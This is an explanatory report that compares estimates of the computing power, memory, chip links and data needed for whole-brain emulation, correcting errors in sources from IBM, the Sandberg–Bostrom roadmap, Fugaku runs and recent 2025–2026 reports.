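In November 2007, Modha published what he called a "naïve extrapolation" to the human cortex. He put the human cortex at about 22 billion neurons, 400 times as many as in IBM's rat-scale network. The rat-scale run had used a machine with 92 teraFLOPS and 8 terabytes of memory, so by his estimate a human-scale run would need 36.8 petaFLOPS and 3.2 petabytes.

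Modha also estimated the traffic between processors, at about 2 petabytes per second. His own assumptions give a much higher figure. If 22 billion neurons each fire once a second through 8,000 synapses, and every synaptic event needs a message of 66 bytes, the total is

22 × 10⁹ × 8,000 × 66 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁶ bytes per second

or about 12 petabytes. (With 66 bits per message instead of 66 bytes, it would be 1.5 petabytes, so a confusion of units may be behind the error.) IBM's program would have sent far less than either figure. In the mouse-scale wiring, one notice served 80 synapses. A human-sized network with the same wiring would need about 145 terabytes per second, even before the program combined notices going to the same processor.

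Modha's figure of 36.8 petaFLOPS is too low for a real-time simulation because he left out the slowdown. The rat-scale run took 9 seconds per simulated second for each hertz of firing rate, and a network 400 times as large on a machine 400 times as large would be no faster. A real-time run would therefore take about 330 petaFLOPS at 1 Hz and about 1.3 exaFLOPS at 4 Hz (an exaFLOPS is 10¹⁸ operations per second).

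Even that assumes that efficiency holds as the machine grows, but it fell between IBM's own runs. Going from the mouse-scale to the rat-scale network, the group used four times as many processors and lost about a third of the speed that perfect scaling would have given. If every further fourfold increase had the same effect, a machine with 400 times as many processors would be another six or seven times slower. A modern machine needs fewer processors for the same speed, so it would probably lose less, but there would still be some loss.

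The neuron count matters less. Zanichelli and colleagues give about 16 billion neurons for the human cortex, well below Modha's 22 billion, but they also cite an estimate of 164 trillion synapses for the neocortex, with a 17 per cent margin of error. Modha's numbers work out to 176 trillion, which is within that margin. Leaving out the rest of the brain also changes little, because the cerebellum's 69 billion neurons add only about 6 trillion synapses.

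Supercomputers have since passed both of Modha's figures. El Capitan, an American machine, reaches 1.74 exaFLOPS, 47 times the computing speed he called for, and has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, 1.7 times his figure. The LineShine run of 2026, with 100 trillion synapses, needed at least 2.7 petabytes of memory. That is somewhat more per synapse than Modha allowed, but his memory estimate was good for one made 19 years earlier.

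But such a machine could run a human-sized version of IBM's random network, not a human brain. Modha mentioned that more complex neurons and synapses would need more resources, but gave no figure.

### The roadmap's levels of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom started from the question that Modha set aside. Since nobody knew how much detail an emulation needs, they listed eleven possible levels, from whole brain regions down to quantum states, and estimated the hardware for most of them. Three of the levels cover the models that neuroscientists discuss most:

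| Level | What the program tracks | Steps per second | Memory | FLOPS | Earliest date, supercomputer prices | Earliest date, commodity prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking network | 10¹⁵ connections between 10¹¹ neurons | 1,000 | 8 petabytes | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 |
| Electrophysiology | 10¹⁵ compartments with 10 variables each | 10,000 | 10 petabytes | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 |
| Metabolome | 10¹⁶ compartments with 100 chemicals each | 10,000 | 1 exabyte | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2087 |

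The dates are for a computer that costs a million dollars and runs the emulation in real time. For a project with a billion dollars, Sandberg and Bostrom move the dates 11 years earlier at supercomputer prices and 19 years earlier at commodity prices. The numbers of neurons and synapses are deliberately round, and the synapse count is about six times more recent estimates of about 170 trillion.

Most of the increase from 10¹⁸ to 10²² comes from the neuron model. At the electrophysiology level, Sandberg and Bostrom give each neuron 10,000 compartments, roughly one per synapse, compared with hundreds in the Fugaku model. They also allow about 1,000 operations for each compartment and use time steps one-tenth as long. The metabolome level adds the concentrations of 100 substances in every compartment.

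Some of the roadmap's arithmetic is wrong. For the spiking network, 10¹⁵ connections with 10 operations each and 1,000 steps per second make 10¹⁹, not 10¹⁸. An appendix gives 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOPS for a brain of Hodgkin-Huxley compartments, but this treats 1,200 operations per millisecond as 1,200 per second. The correct figure is 1.2 × 10²¹. The same entry puts the memory at 1.12 × 10²⁸ bits, but its own assumptions, 14 bytes for each of 10¹⁵ compartments, give 1.12 × 10¹⁷. Zanichelli and colleagues repeat the wrong exponent when they quote 10²⁸ bits as the upper end of the roadmap's range for storage.

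These errors matter less here because the levels are so far apart. The spiking-network figure's assumption that every connection is updated at every step matters more. With 10¹⁵ synapses and a firing rate of 1 Hz, an event-driven program that uses 10 operations per synaptic event would need only 10¹⁶ operations per second. IBM's rat-scale run had about 1,900 operations of nominal capacity per event, which comes to 1.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOPS for the same number of synapses and firing rate. This is close to the roadmap's figure only by coincidence, because Sandberg and Bostrom counted arithmetic that an efficient program can skip, while IBM's figure consists mostly of idle capacity.

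### The forecast dates against real machines

El Capitan provides a test of the dates in the supercomputer column. Zanichelli and colleagues put the typical price of such a supercomputer at 600 million dollars. According to those dates, that sum should have bought about 10²² FLOPS in 2024, enough for the electrophysiology level, but El Capitan is about 7,000 times slower.

A factor of 100 in that gap seems to be another slip. The column's dates fit a starting point of 10¹⁵ FLOPS for a million dollars in 2008. The Roadrunner supercomputer ran at that speed, but elsewhere in the roadmap Sandberg and Bostrom put its price at about 100 million dollars. With that price, their formula puts the three dates seven or eight years later, at 2026, 2041 and 2052.

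Inflation explains a little of the remaining gap, a factor of about 75, but most of it arose because supercomputers became cheaper per operation much more slowly than they had between 1993 and 2008. The forecast from commodity prices was far more accurate. It implies about 0.7 exaFLOPS for 600 million dollars in 2024, and El Capitan was two and a half times faster than that. On the slower commodity trend, a billion dollars buys enough hardware for the spiking-network level in 2023, which is about right, and for the electrophysiology level in 2049.

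Computers for training AI have higher nominal speeds, but these are hard to compare. Zanichelli and colleagues give more than 100 exaFLOPS for a cluster of 100,000 H100 graphics processors. Most of that speed comes from tensor cores, circuits that multiply dense blocks of low-precision numbers. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 forum post with detailed hardware estimates, a brain simulation can't use tensor cores because its memory accesses are too sparse and irregular. Without them, an H100 does about 67 trillion operations per second, so the cluster's speed falls to 6.7 exaFLOPS.

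At that rate, the electrophysiology level would take about 150 million H100s. A forecast cited in the post puts the world's stock of AI processors at the equivalent of 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. Real-time emulation at this level, which needs 10²² FLOPS, is therefore still out of reach, although an emulation running 1,000 times slower would need only a thousandth of that computing speed.

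Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap also covers smaller brains. It assumes a mouse brain has 0.1 per cent as many synapses as a human brain, and a macaque brain 14 per cent. If the work is proportional to the number of synapses, simulating a mouse brain takes 10¹⁵ FLOPS as a spiking network and 10¹⁹ at the electrophysiology level. Many existing computers reach the lower figure, but no supercomputer mentioned so far in this report reaches the higher one.

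### Scaling up the Fugaku run

The whole-cortex run of 2025 seems a better starting point than IBM's, since its neurons have branches and measured electrical properties. But the estimate depends heavily on whether one scales by neurons or by synapses, and on which of Fugaku's speeds one uses.

The nodes used in the run account for about 405 petaFLOPS of Fugaku's speed in the TOP500 test. In a separate benchmark with the same software, the team measured 7.13 petaFLOPS of arithmetic performed. The table gives the formula's result for both figures, using the run's slowdown of 32. The estimate based on the benchmark assumes that the whole-cortex run worked at about the same rate.

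| Target | Factor over the model | Estimate from Fugaku's test speed | Estimate from the arithmetic done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human cortex, 21 billion neurons | 2,300 | 3 × 10²² FLOPS | 5 × 10²⁰ FLOPS |
| Human cortex, 164 trillion synapses | 6,300 | 8 × 10²² FLOPS | 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOPS |
| Whole human brain, 86 billion neurons | 9,600 | 1.2 × 10²³ FLOPS | 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOPS |

The estimates range from 5 × 10²⁰ to 1.2 × 10²³, a factor of more than 200, though all start from the same simulation.

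Scaling by synapses gives a higher figure for the cortex than scaling by neurons because the mouse model has only about 2,900 synapses per neuron. Neither method is clearly right. Most of the model's computation goes to updating compartments, so it depends on the number and size of the neurons. Human cortical neurons would each need more compartments than a mouse's because their dendrites are larger. The number of synapses per neuron is also uncertain. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an electron-microscope study in which primate neurons received two to five times fewer synaptic inputs than mouse neurons, but dividing the human cortex's 164 trillion synapses by its 16 billion neurons gives about 10,000 each. The cerebellum complicates the last row because most of its neurons are small and simple and would need much less computation than cortical neurons.

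The last two columns differ because Fugaku ran at low efficiency, and scaling from the test speed multiplies the idle capacity along with the useful part. The sources do not break down the causes of the idleness, so it is unclear whether a larger run would be equally inefficient. Each node had only 62 neurons to simulate, so it may have spent much of its time fetching data or waiting for other nodes. If so, a model with thousands of neurons per node would use the machine better, and the estimate from test speed would be much too high.

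Other parts of the program would perform worse at human scale, above all the method of sending every spike to every processor. At 1 Hz, the mouse model produces 9,000 spikes per millisecond, and a human brain would produce 86 million. At four bytes per spike, every node would have to receive 344 gigabytes per second to keep up with real time. Programmers would have to replace the method with something like IBM's selective messages, and nobody has measured how efficient this model would be with that change.

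For these reasons, the arithmetic done is a better guide to what the model requires than the test speed, which better indicates what a laboratory would have to buy if nothing improved. The estimate also omits everything missing from the Fugaku model, including plasticity, active dendrites and perhaps two-thirds of the synapses.

### A macaque on Fugaku

Arkhipov extrapolated more cautiously, to a macaque brain rather than a human one. He told GeekWire that a simulation of a whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, "can fit on the full-scale Fugaku system", and that detailed simulations of larger brains may be possible sooner than people had expected.

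The claim is plausible if "fit" refers to memory. Six billion neurons spread over 158,976 nodes is about 38,000 per node. Each Fugaku node has 32 gigabytes, or about 850 kilobytes per neuron. Three hundred compartments with ten variables each take about 24 kilobytes in double precision, and 3,000 synapses at 50 bytes each take another 150 kilobytes. The total, about 174 kilobytes per neuron, is well within the available memory even with a generous allowance for the program's own tables.

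The macaque has about 670 times as many neurons as the mouse-cortex model. If the computing time grew in proportion, the simulation would run about 21,000 times slower than real time, up from 32 times, and one second of activity would take six hours on the whole machine. Better use of the processors might shorten this considerably, but the simulation would still be suited to studying seconds of activity, not days of learning. Arkhipov claimed only technical feasibility.

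### Memory and links between chips

In 2025, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web summary of their longer report, gave the following figures for real-time simulation:

| Brain | Computing speed | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 5 to 10 petaFLOPS | 1 to 2 terabytes |
| Human | about 10 exaFLOPS | 1 to 3 petabytes |

They counted the operations in the equations for one neuron and one synapse, then multiplied by the number of neurons and synapses in each brain, whereas Modha extrapolated from a particular run. Their simpler case has integrate-and-fire neurons. The more complex one has Hodgkin-Huxley neurons with five compartments, and synapses that briefly weaken or strengthen with use. Neither model includes long-term plasticity, so neither could form new memories.

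The forum post traces the human figure through the data that accompany the report. In the more complex case, a neuron needs 3.45 million operations per second and a synapse 80,000, or 8 at each of 10,000 steps:

86 × 10⁹ × 3.45 × 10⁶ ≈ 3 × 10¹⁷ for the neurons

170 × 10¹² × 8 × 10⁴ ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ for the synapses

The synapses account for 98 per cent of the total. This is a surprising result for neurons with compartments, and it arises because the program updates every synapse 10,000 times a second, although a typical synapse receives a spike about once. With event-driven synapses, at about 100 operations per event, their share falls to 1.7 × 10¹⁶ and the total to about 3.2 × 10¹⁷. (The estimate of 0.1 petaFLOPS for a mouse, given earlier, probably assumes event-driven synapses as well.)

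*Building Brains on a Computer*, a 2026 essay by Schons, who led the work on the 2025 report, describes the same figures differently. It puts a mouse brain at about 20 GPUs and a human brain at about 20,000, for neurons of the simplest possible kind. But the five-compartment case needs 14 exaFLOPS in the underlying data, so the forum post is probably right about which model the figure describes. Getting 10 exaFLOPS from 20,000 GPUs would also take 500 trillion operations per second from each, which an H100 reaches only with its tensor cores. Schons's earlier *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* gave 1 to 10 million operations per second for a neuron with its synapses. For 86 billion neurons that makes at most 0.9 exaFLOPS, less than a tenth of the 10 exaFLOPS figure. The three numbers come from closely related sources but span a factor of ten or more, which shows how loose such estimates are.

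Trends in hardware explain why Zanichelli and colleagues consider memory and the links between chips a tighter limit than arithmetic. Over the past 20 years or so, peak computing speed has grown 3-fold every two years, memory speed 1.6-fold, and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold. Memory capacity has also grown more slowly than computing speed. El Capitan is 42,400 times as fast as the Earth Simulator, a Japanese supercomputer of 2004, but has only 540 times the memory.

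Extrapolations that count only FLOPS are unreliable because memory has grown more slowly than computing speed. IBM's BlueGene/L had 87 bytes of memory for every 1,000 FLOPS, and El Capitan has about 3. El Capitan has the computing speed of nearly 19,000 of the machines that ran the rat-scale network, but the memory of only 675.

The forum post estimates how many H100s a human brain emulation would need for each resource. Its author made the estimates with help from an AI model and describes them as rough.

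| Limit | Every synapse updated at every step, no long-term learning | Event-driven synapses, lower precision, with long-term learning |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 209,000 | about 5,000 |
| Memory capacity | 34,000 | about 40,000 |
| Memory speed | about 9 million | no longer the limit |

In the first case, the processors would have to read 27 exabytes of synapse data per second, so memory speed is by far the tightest limit. Event-driven updating removes almost all of that traffic and most of the arithmetic. Memory capacity then determines the size of the machine, because each synapse takes up memory whether or not a spike arrives, and learning roughly doubles the storage each synapse needs.

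The post's central estimate is 20,000 H100s, which cost about $40,000 per hour. The author reduces the estimate from 40,000 H100s by assuming that a program can delete the weakest synapses, perhaps half of them or more. Nobody has tested this on a detailed brain model. Some of those synapses might hold memories, so 40,000 H100s is the safer estimate for emulating a particular person.

The links between chips also limit speed, and adding chips does not remove this limit. Schons attributes the slow speed of the Fudan simulation mainly to communication, because its 14,000 GPUs spent much of their time waiting for spikes from one another. The post's author expects a human emulation to run at no more than about five times real time. At 100 times real time, each 0.1-millisecond step of simulated time would have to finish within a microsecond, which is about as long as one message takes to cross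 the network and return.

### Matching a brain's abilities

A separate set of estimates covers how much computing power a machine needs to do what a brain does, by any method. Writers often put these next to emulation estimates because both are given in FLOPS and refer to the human brain.

The best-known estimate comes from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOPS are enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software, and unlikely that more than 10²¹ are necessary. He did not claim that anyone had such software or knew how to write it.

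An older method, listed in the roadmap's appendix, starts from the retina. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared the retina with computer programs that do a similar job, detecting edges and motion in images, and scaled the result up to the size of a brain. This gave about 10¹⁴ instructions per second. However, the rest of the brain may not resemble the retina, and for most of it no equivalent program existed.

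AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, estimated the brain's communication instead of its arithmetic, using a supercomputer benchmark that counts how many links of a network a machine can follow per second. If a spike crossing a synapse counts as following one link, then 180 to 320 trillion synapses at an average of 0.1 to 2 spikes per second give between 1.8 × 10¹³ and 6.4 × 10¹⁴ links per second. This measure suits brain simulation better than FLOPS do, because moving spikes around is what slows most large runs. But it treats each synapse as a simple link and leaves out any computation in the dendrites.

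Matching a person's abilities and emulating their brain differ most in how much memory they require. The roadmap's appendix includes an estimate by the psychologist Thomas Landauer, who inferred from memory experiments that people retain about two bits per second while awake. Over a lifetime that adds up to 1.5 × 10⁹ bits, or less than 200 megabytes. An emulation needs petabytes because it has to store every synapse, including those that never affect what the person can recall.

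Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOPS is within the nominal speed of a single H100, counting its tensor cores, while the forum post's emulation needs 10,000 to 40,000 H100s. The two results do not conflict, because an emulation must contain something that corresponds to a person's neurons, while a program that plays chess or translates a letter as well as that person need not. It would therefore be a mistake to take 10¹⁵ FLOPS as the hardware requirement for whole-brain emulation, or to take 10²² FLOPS as evidence that machines must be that fast to match human abilities.

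### Whether data or hardware is the constraint

All these calculations assume that researchers have the values to put into the model. Schons considers obtaining these values the real difficulty, writing that "the central challenge of brain emulation is not to store or compute the ...". Zanichelli and colleagues likewise call the shortage of data a more fundamental limitation than memory or links between chips.

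The worm *C. elegans* is their best evidence. It has about 300 neurons, and biologists published its wiring in 1986. Schons estimates that a single chip from the 1980s could have run 2,000 simple model neurons, so computing power has not been an obstacle for some 40 years. Yet no one has built a convincing digital worm. The best recordings cover about half of the worm's neurons, and only for minutes, partly because the animal twists as it crawls. The worm may be unusually awkward to record, and its neurons mostly do not spike, but the case still shows that ample hardware and a wiring diagram are not enough.

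Optical methods can record about a million cells at 20 images per second, or 20 million measurements per second. Schons puts the requirement at 14 billion measurements per second for a mouse brain and 17.2 trillion for a human one. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every cell in a human brain will never be possible. If they are right, modellers would have to infer how neurons behave from their structure and chemistry. The size of a synapse in mouse cortex predicts its strength fairly well, which gives this approach some support, but no one has used it to set the values for a whole brain.

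Mapping the wiring is more tractable, though expensive. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that a map of the mouse brain would require up to 17 years and 7 to 21 billion dollars for human proofreading alone. Schons now thinks better microscopy and automatic proofreading could cut the cost of the first mouse map to the low hundreds of millions of dollars, or even 100 million. If the 100 million dollar figure is scaled up a thousandfold, the first human map would cost about 100 billion dollars, far more than a supercomputer at 600 million.

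Simulating learning requires another kind of data. Electron microscopy destroys the tissue, so it shows each synapse at one moment and not how the synapse changes over hours or days. The forum post suggests growing neurons in dishes, stimulating them and measuring what happens. Nobody knows how many measurements it would take to work out the rules by which synapses change, but a million might cost $100 million, and 100 million might cost $5 billion to $10 billion.

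Opinion has shifted on what is most likely to hold emulation back. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom thought it was computing power and money for scanning facilities. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to quantify the question with a model in which emulation arrives only when computing, scanning and neuroscience are all ready. He ran the model 100,000 times, each time drawing random values for the required level of detail, a budget between a million and a billion dollars, the future price of computing, and the time that scanning and neuroscience would take.

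In the scenarios where emulation arrived, the median date was 2064, and half the dates fell between 2053 and 2080. Computing was the last requirement to be met in 56 per cent of cases, neuroscience in 35 per cent and scanning in 8 per cent. When Sandberg used a different set of historical computer prices, computing fell to 32 per cent, while neuroscience rose to 51 and scanning to 17. The median date moved only five years earlier, to 2059.

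The model therefore cannot be used to determine which constraint matters most, because the answer changes with the price data. Sandberg warned that it largely combines his own guesses. He assumed that scientists would work out how to turn a scan into a working model, and drew the time this would take from a broad distribution that was not based on any comparable project. He also left out memory because he expected it to be sufficient many years before processing speed was. The 2025 estimates suggest the opposite for event-driven programs.

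Schons's argument is stronger for a mouse brain. About 20 GPUs would run the kind of model that current data can support, and Fugaku has already simulated the cortex in more detail than the data justify. For a human brain, the answer depends on the level of detail. Existing machines can hold a human-sized network of point neurons, but if an emulation needs 10,000 compartments per neuron, no computer comes close to running it in real time, however good the data are.

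Better data could also change the hardware estimate by showing which details a model can omit. The estimate of 10 exaFLOPS is roughly right, or even too high, if five compartments per neuron are enough, but it must rise if neurons need hundreds or if supporting cells and chemical signals matter. The roadmap's estimates range from 10¹⁵ FLOPS for a model of averaged groups of neurons to 10⁴³ for a model of single molecules, and this spread comes far more from ignorance about biology than from uncertainty about computers.

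Hardware also affects the data problem, because researchers have to run a model many times to fit it. Zanichelli and colleagues left this work out of their estimates because it varies too much from one model to another. The Blue Brain Project's calibration, which used 50 short simulations to set ten parameters, gives some idea of how much computing is needed. For a macaque model that runs 21,000 times slower than real time, the same procedure would occupy all of Fugaku for about 80 days, and a realistic model would have far more than ten parameters to fit. Developing an emulation would therefore probably require a larger machine than running one.

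Current forecasts depend mostly on data and money. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes human emulation as "likely a few decades away". Schons's optimistic estimate is a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He adds that costs could easily be ten times higher and the human emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer. He expects the first human emulation to combine data from many people and to lack any one person's memories or personality.
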